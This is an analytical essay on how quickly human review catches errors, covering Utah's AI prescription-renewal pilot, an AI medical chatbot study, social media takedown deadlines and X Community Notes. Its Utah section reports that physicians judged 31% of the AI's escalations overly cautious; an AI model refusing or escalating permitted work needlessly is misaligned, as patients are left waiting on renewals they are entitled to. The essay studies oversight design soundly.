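Holding advice for review protects patients only from errors that the doctor recognises in the draft. It helps little when the chatbot didn't ask a question it should have. In the AMIE simulation, each scenario came with ten warning signs worth asking about, and AMIE covered 64% of them on average, more than either human group. To catch the rest, a reviewer who sees only the transcript has to notice that those questions are missing, then delay the advice further to get the answers.

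Patients can wait days for a clinician to answer a secure message. *Characterizing Patient-Clinician Communication in Secure Medical Messages*, which analyses about 1.8 million replies, reports a median response time of 0.6 days, or roughly 14 hours. About 4% of responses took more than five days. The data are old, but in *What doctors wish patients knew about using a patient portal*, the American Medical Association still advises patients to allow 72 hours for a response and not to use the portal for urgent questions.

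Some patients will do so anyway because they don't know their problem is urgent. Two of Biro's four planted errors involved such cases. A parent who thinks a child has a stomach bug may be content to wait for a reply, but if the child has ketoacidosis, even a perfect answer 14 hours later could be too late to help.

COVID-19 antiviral pills are authorised only for the first five days after symptoms begin. Mermin-Bunnell, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Natural Language Processing of Patient-Initiated Electronic Health Record Messages*, studied about 3,000 patients in Atlanta who had reported a positive home test by message. Staff first opened the message after an average of 364 minutes for patients who got the pills and 490 minutes for those who didn't. Faster opening was still associated with getting the pills after adjustment for age, weight and other illnesses. This doesn't prove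 that slow replies kept anyone from getting treatment, because patients' preferences and vaccination status also affect who gets the pills. The two-hour gap is also small compared with the five-day limit, but the times varied greatly, so a minority of messages that sat unopened for days may account for much of the difference.

A clinic that holds advice for review therefore needs an exception for emergencies. Under a strict reading of the rule in the AMIE simulation, even "go to hospital now" is individual advice that must wait for a doctor. It would be safer for the software to send that instruction and alert a doctor immediately, since a needless trip to hospital usually does less harm than a missed emergency. How reliably AMIE would give the instruction to real patients is unknown, because nobody in the Boston study needed emergency care.

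For problems that can wait hours but not days, software can sort the queue of patients' messages and leave the advice to the doctor. In a test on 2,907 new messages, a program built by Mermin-Bunnell and colleagues identified 96% of those that reported a positive COVID-19 test. The researchers did not test whether patients then got treatment sooner. A patient whose message the program misses could wait longer than before, because other messages move ahead of it.

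## Utah's AI prescription renewals: review before, soon after and by sample

In the AMIE simulation, a doctor read every message before the patient saw it, however well the software performed. Utah and Doctronic, a health technology startup, have agreed on a way to relax that kind of review in stages for an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Renewing a prescription normally takes a licensed clinician, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees. Deseret News (2026) reported the approval of Doctronic's 12-month pilot in January 2026.

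A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed medicines, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The software then either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician, who decides.

### From every renewal to one in ten

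The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the agreement has signatures from October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
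| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

In phase one, renewals are reviewed before they take effect. Phase two could be near-real-time review, but only if physicians work quickly, and the agreement sets no deadline for them. For most of the harms that matter, phase three is a retrospective audit. The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure things such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing threshold.

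Accounts differ on whether the 250 means patients or prescriptions. In the signed agreement, it means patients. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase. The office's list of changes to the contract does not include a change to this requirement. The 10% figure may come from phase three.

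In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* predicted that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of medicine's first large deployments of an autonomous agent. The pilot has moved more slowly than that, and on the public evidence, phases two and three are still plans. Around August, Fierce Healthcare still placed it in phase one, and the office's FAQ mentions no move to phase two. The original term ended in October 2026, and according to the FAQ, the office has to decide whether to continue the pilot.

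### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders were among its authors. The study also looked at treating new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages, without the number of cases. Converted to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

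| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted it | 22 |
| **AI escalated the request** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. A second reviewer might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first physician approved, but nobody re-read those.

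For its newer pilots, in which AI starts treatments, the office requires physicians and AI to agree at least 95% of the time. Doctronic doesn't have to meet that standard, but its result would fail on the first figure and pass on the second.

The 3% figure is also hard to interpret without case counts. If the AI had recommended 180 renewals, 3% would be about five cases, and the true share that neither physician would accept could be from about 1% to 6%.

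Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has started an independent review but not finished it, according to *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board. The slides also report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The office now expects companies to publish this comparison, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The comparison is sensible because physicians often differ over borderline cases, but it can miss errors, since two physicians who read the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

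About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at most. These results are reassuring about the AI and physician together, but they can't show what would have happened without a physician, because one had approved every renewal.

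### What makes a wrong renewal easier to undo

The software can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug. The patient has usually taken the medicine before, so a severe reaction to a first dose is unlikely. The agreement excludes controlled substances, which people may misuse or sell, and the company also left out injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

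Pharmacists provide another check, since they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. In phase two, a physician who reviewed a renewal the same day could also often cancel it before the patient collected it. A monthly review is much less useful for this, because the patient might have finished a 30-day supply by then.

A later check can still miss errors if it relies on the same information the AI used. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what a dispensing record may leave out: recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. A patient who takes an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug a poor choice. If the patient doesn't mention the diagnosis, a physician who reads the AI's notes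 a day later won't know about it either.

Other errors can harm patients before the review. The original list of 192 drugs included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can also cause one. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. In its memo, the office proposes that patients on the blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, have current laboratory results on file, and see a physician at about 90 days.

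The office argues that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so access to full medical records would improve safety only modestly. The list does exclude warfarin and lithium, but it includes metformin, several statins and levothyroxine, and according to the office's memo, a dispensing record may lack kidney, liver and thyroid test results. The office recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, while still serving those who decline. A strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults.

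### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in an April letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision because the patient may have new side effects or need a different dose. Without one, they warned, people could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that the state had not consulted the board before the agreement took effect.

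The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Its main argument was that a physician still approved every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't justify phases two and three, which remove that protection.

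In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight. The office had already begun giving critics a larger role, and it has since set up a joint working group with the board.

In its memo, the office makes a better case for the later phases by comparing the AI with ordinary practice. Clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Refusing a renewal can also hurt people. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take medicines as prescribed, though only some of those deaths involve trouble getting a renewal.

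The memo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old test results and trends also matter most in long-term disease. The memo gives no error rate for ordinary refills, so it can't show whether the AI does better or worse than a busy clinician.

### What 250 clean reviews can rule out

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 12 per 1,000, by the same calculation as for the 100 Boston chats.

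| Renewals checked, none with a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 348 |
| 250 | 12 |
| 1,250 | 2.4 |

The third row uses a total of 1,250 renewals for phases one and two, though patients with several prescriptions would add more. If none of these renewals had a serious error, phase three could begin with an undetected rate of up to 2.4 serious errors per 1,000 renewals.

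The first row shows why the switch to 250 prescriptions per group was an improvement. Only five of the 192 drugs on the original list were in the class that prevents clots, so if patients had requested every drug equally often, about seven of 250 renewals would have been from that class. Physicians could have found no errors in those seven even if the AI got a third of such cases wrong. If the new groups match the list's nine drug classes, physicians would check 250 renewals from the clot-prevention class, and 2,250 in total before every class had advanced.

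All these limits assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. The doctors in Biro's simulation caught only about a third of the errors in drafted messages. If Doctronic's reviewers did no better, finding no serious errors in 250 renewals would be compatible with a true rate of about 36 per 1,000. The state could measure what share of errors the reviewers catch by planting known errors among the cases, as Biro did. This would be safe in phase one as long as the planted cases could never reach a pharmacy.

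### How long a sample takes to find a rare error

In phase three, a serious error comes to light through sampling only if it happens to be in the sample. On average, the number of renewals before this happens is

1 ÷ (share sampled × error rate).

Suppose, using invented figures, that Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and that 1 in 1,000 contains a serious error. With a 5% sample, physicians would read 50 renewals a month. They would take 20 months on average to reach the first serious error, and they would need five years to have a 95% chance of finding one. A 10% sample would halve both times, to 10 months and two and a half years. The pilot can last at most three years, including both extensions the law allows. A 95% chance of finding an error would therefore take most of the pilot with a 10% sample and longer than the pilot with a 5% sample.

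As with sampled X-ray reports, most patients with an error would fall outside the sample. They or a pharmacist would have to notice the error, or they would have to wait for the next renewal, when the software may repeat it.

Small samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If an update made 5% of renewals wrong, a month's sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones.

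The same 50 reviews could do more if physicians chose the cases by risk. If blood thinners made up 5% of renewals, physicians could review every one of those renewals with the same amount of work. If most serious errors involved those drugs, physicians would have a chance to catch most of those errors before patients received the pills. They would still need a few random checks on other drugs in case they had misjudged the risks. Doctronic also promises to have a language model check every interaction. That could find errors far sooner than a monthly sample, but the agreement includes no estimate of the share of errors it would catch.

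### Tightening review again

Utah has since used the same staged design for a riskier task. Nolla Health's system can start treatment for acne, though only with creams and other topical drugs. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after issue for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The daily review gives the second stage the deadline that Doctronic's agreement lacks. (The office's FAQ gives longer intervals for pilots of this kind, with weekly reviews followed by monthly samples.)

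The office says companies in these newer pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which the system returns to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement lets the office end the pilot at any time but has no automatic return to phase one.

Changes to the software would be another reason to go back. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found 31% of its escalations too cautious. The state welcomes caution in a new system but would like less of it in the long run. A retuned system would approve some cases that the old version would have sent to a physician, so a clean record on the old version's approvals would be weak evidence that the new ones were safe.

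## Deadlines for removing illegal content from social media

Social media platforms publish nearly everything first and review a small part of it later, whereas Utah's physicians approve each prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, at least in phase one. In the process Goldstein and colleagues describe, software compares uploads with known examples of banned material and ideally blocks a match before anyone sees it. If nothing matches, the post goes live. Software may flag it later because it is popular or spreads suspiciously, or a user or public authority may report it. Software or a moderator then decides whether it stays up. An author whose post is removed can appeal, ideally to a human.

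Oversight latency consists mainly of the time before anyone flags a post and the time the platform takes to decide and act after it is notified. Legal deadlines limit only the time after notification.

### How long illegal posts stayed up in 2024

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, requires large platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used more than 510,000 entries from 2024 in which five platforms said they acted because the content was illegal. The study measured the time from posting to removal and fitted an exponential curve for each platform, assuming that a post has the same chance of removal every day.

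| Platform | Removals | Fitted mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright claims, which made up 92% of its entries and had a mean delay of 276 days, perhaps because rights holders often find old videos. For hate speech, the mean delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, so the two platforms are much closer than they appear in the table. TikTok's means ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud.

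The audit also leaves out illegal content that platforms record as a breach of their own terms of service. Platforms cite those terms for more than 99% of their moderation decisions, which saves them from making a legal judgment. The omitted content may include clips that filters delete within seconds, so the typical delay may be shorter than these figures. The figures could also be too low, because the database can't include illegal posts that nobody found and the fitted curves give too little weight to the longest delays.

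Most of the delay probably comes before detection. Most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action in their 2024 transparency reports. More recently, TikTok reviewed about 89% to 90% of hate speech notices within 24 hours in a European Commission monitoring exercise, according to Digital Policy Alert. If platforms act within a day of a report but posts stay up for months, most of that time must pass before the report. This reasoning is convincing for YouTube's 286 days but weaker for TikTok's six, because a few very slow cases can raise the mean to several days even if the median is under one. Truong and colleagues want platforms to publish the time of detection as well, which would show how much of the delay comes before it.

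### Simulating faster removal

To estimate the effect of faster removal, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts with about 1.8 million follower links, taken from Twitter data. At each step, a user can post something new, reshare a message from their feed or do nothing. Users favour messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new messages are illegal. Each illegal message has a fixed chance of removal per step, and removal deletes it from every feed. They ran each setting 70 times and compared the results with 70 runs without removals.

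When the mean delay was below about nine hours, removal cut the illegal share of users' feeds by at least 95% and reduced views and the number of people reached by similar amounts. With a mean delay of one day, views and reach fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect on the illegal share of feeds. Of the five platforms, only TikTok and Facebook had fitted delays below 46 days.

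The nine hours are a mean, not a deadline. Under the exponential assumption, 37% of illegal posts would still be up after nine hours and 5% after 27 hours.

The nine-hour result may also be too optimistic. The model appears to advance one day per step, because it bases each user's activity per step on average daily posting. With a mean delay of nine hours, 93% of illegal posts would be gone after one day, and with a mean of one day, 63% would. These shares are close to the reported reductions in exposure, so the results may largely reflect how many posts disappear in the first step. Real posts can reach much of their audience within hours. In the Facebook data described earlier, removals at a median of 21 hours prevented only 21% of expected engagement, about a third of the simulated benefit for a similar delay.

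Other assumptions could push the result either way. The model assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones, that all types of illegal post are equally easy to detect, and that users don't change what they post when moderation gets faster. It also leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which are central to TikTok. In the model, removal within hours prevents far more exposure than removal after days, and removal after several months prevents very little. This general pattern is more believable than the exact thresholds.

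### One hour, three hours and 48 hours

Germany once gave platforms 24 hours to take down clearly unlawful posts and a week to deal with less obvious cases. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has replaced such general limits with a duty to act "expeditiously", but some governments set fixed deadlines for certain kinds of content or notice.

| | EU | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Terrorist content | Unlawful content | Intimate images shared without consent |
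| Time limit | 1 hour | 3 hours | 48 hours |
| What starts the clock | A removal order from a national authority | A court order or a reasoned government notice | A valid request from the person shown |
| Who first judges the content | The authority | The court or government | The platform |

Under European Union Regulation 2021/784, the one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content starts when the platform receives the removal order. If the order has obvious errors or lacks essential information, the hour starts only after the authority clarifies the order. Technical problems outside the platform's control also postpone the start. Except in an emergency, an authority must explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending that platform its first order.

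India cut its time limit for removing illegal content from 36 hours to three on 20 February 2026 (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*). The rules cover content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. According to Chambers, an ordinary user's complaint doesn't trigger the three-hour limit. Platforms have seven days to resolve most such complaints, down from 15.

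U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image shared without consent within 48 hours of a request from the person in it or someone acting for them. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was shared without consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act covers AI-generated fakes as well as real photographs.

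None of these deadlines limits how long content can stay online before anyone notices it. Suppose officials find a terrorist video three days after it appears and spend another day checking it. If the platform then takes the full hour it is allowed, that hour is about 1% of the time the video was online, so faster detection would help much more than a shorter deadline.

### Compliance with the one-hour rule

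Platforms usually obey removal orders. According to a Dutch government evaluation, WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), platforms carried out almost all of the roughly 330 Dutch orders in 2024 and 2025 on time. In Germany, platforms failed to carry out about two of the 245 orders in 2025 (0.8%), according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Across the EU, platforms took the content down in 92% of cases as of April 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many removals met the one-hour limit.

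According to the Dutch evaluation, the main delay comes before a removal order is issued. Staff search for terrorist content by hand, several reviewers usually assess it, and the police check that removal won't disrupt an investigation. About three quarters of the flagged content never leads to an order, because it isn't clearly terrorist content or has already disappeared.

The one-hour rule also covers very little content. EU countries issued about 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists 15 removals under these orders, including three whole accounts.

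Authorities send referrals much more often than removal orders. A referral asks a platform to check content against its own rules. Compliance is voluntary, and there is no one-hour limit. German police sent 29,792 deletion requests in 2025, about 120 for each removal order, and platforms complied with more than 90% of them. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the drop in German removal orders, from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025, to these requests. A quick request may work better than a formal order when a platform is willing to remove the content.

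There is less evidence about the newer rules. The US Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the 48-hour limit on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq. Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* (2026) suggested that Meta, YouTube and X could struggle to meet India's 3-hour limit.

### When the removal is the error

The harm from wrongly removing a post also grows with time. The author loses the audience that would have seen the post while it was down. Judging by the Facebook data, a post about news probably loses most of that audience within about a day. A platform can easily restore such a post two weeks later, but few people will still want to read it, especially if it announced a demonstration that is already over.

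Posts that draw views for longer lose less of their audience while they are down. With the YouTube half-life of 8.8 days cited earlier, a video restored after two weeks would still have about a third of its audience to come. The share may be smaller if the ranking software ranks recent uploads higher.

The EU's terrorist content rules allow appeals, but the deadlines are much longer than those for removal. If a removal order comes from another country, the post's author has 48 hours to ask the authority where the platform is based to examine it, and that authority has another 72 hours to decide, so the process can take five days. If the platform removed the post itself, using measures the regulation requires, it must answer a complaint within two weeks. Platforms must keep removed material for six months so that they can restore it after a successful challenge.

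The DSA covers a wider range of removals. Under its Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, and platforms must reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise complaint decisions, and platforms may not decide them solely by automated means. These rules don't clearly require a person to study every case. An employee could approve an answer proposed by software in seconds and might apply little judgment of their own.

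The DSA also requires platforms to publish how many decisions they reverse and the median time they take to decide a complaint. The median excludes the time before the author complains, and the reversal count excludes people who never appeal. To measure the harm, platforms would need to report how long each restored post was down and how much of its usual audience it lost.

Recent counts of orders to remove terrorist content show why reversals are a poor guide to the error rate. In Germany, six of the 245 orders in 2025 drew objections, and all the objections succeeded. In the Netherlands, nobody has objected to an order. The Dutch orders may have been more accurate, or the people who posted the content may not have known how to object or may not have thought it worth the trouble. Officials issued all these orders, so the counts don't measure how often automated filters remove lawful posts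 or how quickly platforms restore them.

### Do deadlines cause over-removal?

Critics of deadlines argue that rushed platforms will delete lawful posts to avoid fines. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 24-hour rule in 2020 partly because it left no time to wait for a judge's ruling. The US Act gives platforms an incentive to over-remove, because they risk a penalty for leaving an illegal image up but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" suspected deepfakes unless they are clearly lawful. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal.

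For a January 2026 report on the one-hour rule, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts from authorities, platforms, universities and civil society. It found that companies, especially smaller ones, are likely to defer to the authority because the regulation doesn't let them contest an order before carrying it out. Two final orders within a year can also lead an authority to designate a platform as "exposed to terrorist content" and require extra measures. Platforms may delete more in advance to avoid this designation. The interviews are good evidence of how these pressures work, but the sample wasn't representative, so they can't show how many lawful posts are removed. FRA also found that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, so if over-removal is common, it may affect them more than others.

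A short deadline has a different effect when someone else has already made the decision. Under the one-hour rule, the authority can take days to judge a post, and the platform's hour is mainly for carrying out the order. Shortening that hour makes it harder for the platform to notice a bad order, but doesn't hurry the official who wrote it. India's rule works similarly, so the main danger there is that the government orders too much. The US deadline does limit the time for judgment, because the platform has to assess the request itself. (Laboratory studies of time pressure bear on how much worse such hurried judgments are.)

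There is little evidence on outcomes. The Dutch evaluation found no sign of structural over-removal, but no one has appealed the authority's decisions, so no court has reviewed them.

Truong and colleagues reproduce data from the Future of Free Speech project on comments that vanished from Facebook and YouTube over two weeks in June and July 2023, when Germany still had its 24-hour rule:

| | Comments that vanished | Share of those that were legal |
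|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Facebook, France | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| YouTube, France | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.1% | 94.6% |

The last column is weaker evidence against the German deadline than it appears. On Facebook, a smaller share of comments disappeared in Germany than in France, which would be unexpected if the deadline had caused mass deletion. On YouTube, Germany had the highest share of the three countries. Some users deleted their own comments, and platforms may remove legal comments, such as spam, under their own rules. With only three countries and no data from before the German rule, the comparison can't separate the deadline's effect from these other causes.

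Deadlines give platforms an incentive to remove too much, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. In a better test, independent lawyers would judge random samples of posts removed before and after a deadline took effect, and the results would be compared with those from a country without a deadline. Regulators could have done this when India shortened its deadline from 36 hours to three, if platforms had kept the removed posts and given researchers access to them.

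### Slowing a post while someone reviews it

A platform that isn't sure about a post can make it less visible instead of removing it, for example by no longer recommending it or by placing it lower in feeds. Truong and colleagues suggest doing this for borderline cases and removing only the obvious ones immediately. Goldstein and colleagues also recommend research on slowing the spread of posts.

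Suppose half of a post's audience sees it within six hours, as in the first worked example, and a careful review takes 12 hours. If the post spreads at its normal rate, 75% of the audience will have seen it before the reviewer decides. If the platform slows the spread to a quarter of that rate, the half-life becomes 24 hours and only 29% will have seen it by then. If the post is illegal, removing it can still prevent 71% of the exposure. If it is lawful, the platform can restore its normal ranking, and the rest of the audience will see it late, if they are still interested.

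Slowing a lawful post this way still harms its author, though less than removal would. If software wrongly slows thousands of news posts, many of them will be out of date by the time a reviewer clears them. The authors may also not notice, because their posts are still there. The DSA therefore treats a demotion much like a removal, requiring the platform to give reasons and allowing the author to complain. Platforms could also limit how long a post stays slowed without a human decision, so that a long queue doesn't make the slowdown permanent.

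A platform can gain time by reducing a post's visibility, but only until it receives an EU removal order for that post. It must then disable access to the post within one hour.

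## Community Notes on X: corrections that arrive hours later

A platform can also leave a false post up and attach a correction. X, formerly Twitter, does this through Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers decide which ones everyone sees. The post goes live immediately, so the note is near-real-time review at best. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so researchers have been able to measure how much less effective corrections are when they come late.

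### How X decides which notes to show

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* that new contributors start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's software infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and selects notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, so a majority isn't enough.

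Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula, which predicts each rating:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its good ratings, so its helpfulness score stays low. X normally shows a note only if that score reaches 0.40 and the note's viewpoint is not too far to either side.

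The software also pulls every score towards zero, as if about nine extra raters had found the note average. A note with *k* real ratings must therefore beat the expected rating by an average of 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*), which is 0.76 with 10 ratings and 0.47 with 50. This stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also means that even a well-liked note may have to wait for more people to rate it.

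X holds a successful note for another 30 to 60 minutes before showing it. The note's status can change until two weeks after it was written, when it locks. Of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X showed 91,670, or 10.7%.

### Six hours, 15 hours or 14 days

Published delays differ mainly because some studies measure from the post and others from the note. *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) and *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) measure from the post. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) measures from the note until it gets a verdict, whether helpful or not. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report both delays.

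| Study | Notes from | Clock starts at | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Dec 2022 – Dec 2023 | Post | 14.3 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023 – May 2025 | Post | 15.3 hours |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Mar 2024 – Mar 2025 | Post | 15.6 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023 – May 2025 | Note | 6.2 hours |
| Purnell (human notes) | Sept 2025 – Mar 2026 | Note | 6.3 hours |

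The studies agree well once delays measured from the post are separated from delays measured from the note. Oversight latency for the post is the longer of the two, because the post is already spreading before anyone writes a note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict, so detecting the post and writing the note took longer than rating the note.

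Averages are much higher than medians because some notes arrive on very old posts. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a mean delay of 65.7 hours from the post. Fortune (2025) reports an average of 14 days from a study by the research group DDIA. This is very unlikely to be the time from note to display, because statuses lock after two weeks and almost every note would have had to take the maximum. The average more likely measures time from the post and includes a few very late notes.

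X has since rebuilt its scoring system to work faster, though this doesn't shorten the time people take to write and rate notes. According to Social Media Today, X said notes had gone live as little as 14.5 minutes after someone wrote them and 18 minutes after the post. In Purnell's data, only 16% of the human-written notes that reached a verdict did so within two hours.

Rating notes may now take longer than writing them on posts that readers already doubt. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines posts that users asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. The first note was written a median of half an hour after the first question to Grok, while the first displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. The second figure covers fewer posts because most never got a visible note.

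### How much a late note still prevents

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone proposed a note between March and June 2023. X showed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers recorded views, replies, likes and reposts every five minutes.

To estimate what would have happened without a note, the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each noted post. This was a weighted average of other posts whose proposed notes never appeared, with the weights chosen so that the average closely tracked the noted post in the hours before its note. Any gap that opened between the two afterward was the estimated effect of the note. As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had arrived an hour early and found no effect in that hour.

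In the 48 hours after they appeared, notes cut reposts by 46.1%, but they cut total reposts since posting by only 11.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that about a quarter of reposts were still to come when the typical note appeared. The last column below uses the same calculation, and each row covers a quarter of the noted posts.

| Delay from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Reposts still to come |
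|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

A note's effect on the remaining reposts weakened only slightly over the first two days, but its total benefit fell much faster because fewer reposts were left to prevent. If reposts stand in for harm, the last column is a rough harm curve for misleading posts. After 47 hours, notes had no clear effect on total reposts, and views and replies grew faster than expected (by 13.6% and 27.0%). Very late notes may draw attention to posts that people had forgotten.

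This is rare direct evidence on latency, because it compares the same kind of correction at different delays and measures what happened to real posts. However, the delays were not random. Popular posts tend to get notes sooner, and raters may agree quickly on an obvious fake that people are also easier to dissuade from sharing. Slaughter and colleagues therefore describe the differences between delays as associations, not causal effects. It is hard to doubt that later notes prevent fewer reposts, since a note can't prevent those that have already happened, but the exact size of the drop from one delay to the next is less certain. X could run a cleaner test over a small range of delays by randomising how long it holds successful notes.

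The evidence that notes reduce sharing is stronger. Renault and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.40 threshold. Visible notes roughly halved further reposts, but cut the total by only 16% to 21%. In their data, half of all reposts came within five hours and 80% within 16 hours. The half-life cited earlier for Twitter posts in general is only 24 minutes, so there is more time to review posts that attract notes than most others. Even so, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5% of helpful notes appear by the post's half-life.

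### AI writes, people rate

AI accounts have proposed notes since September 2025. Human raters are what Baum and Laux call a gate, since no AI note appears without their agreement. Delaying a correct note has an unusual drawback, because the false post keeps spreading while the raters decide.

Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers the first seven months. AI accounts wrote 93 notes in the first month and 8,109 in February 2026.

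| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated helpful, of those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
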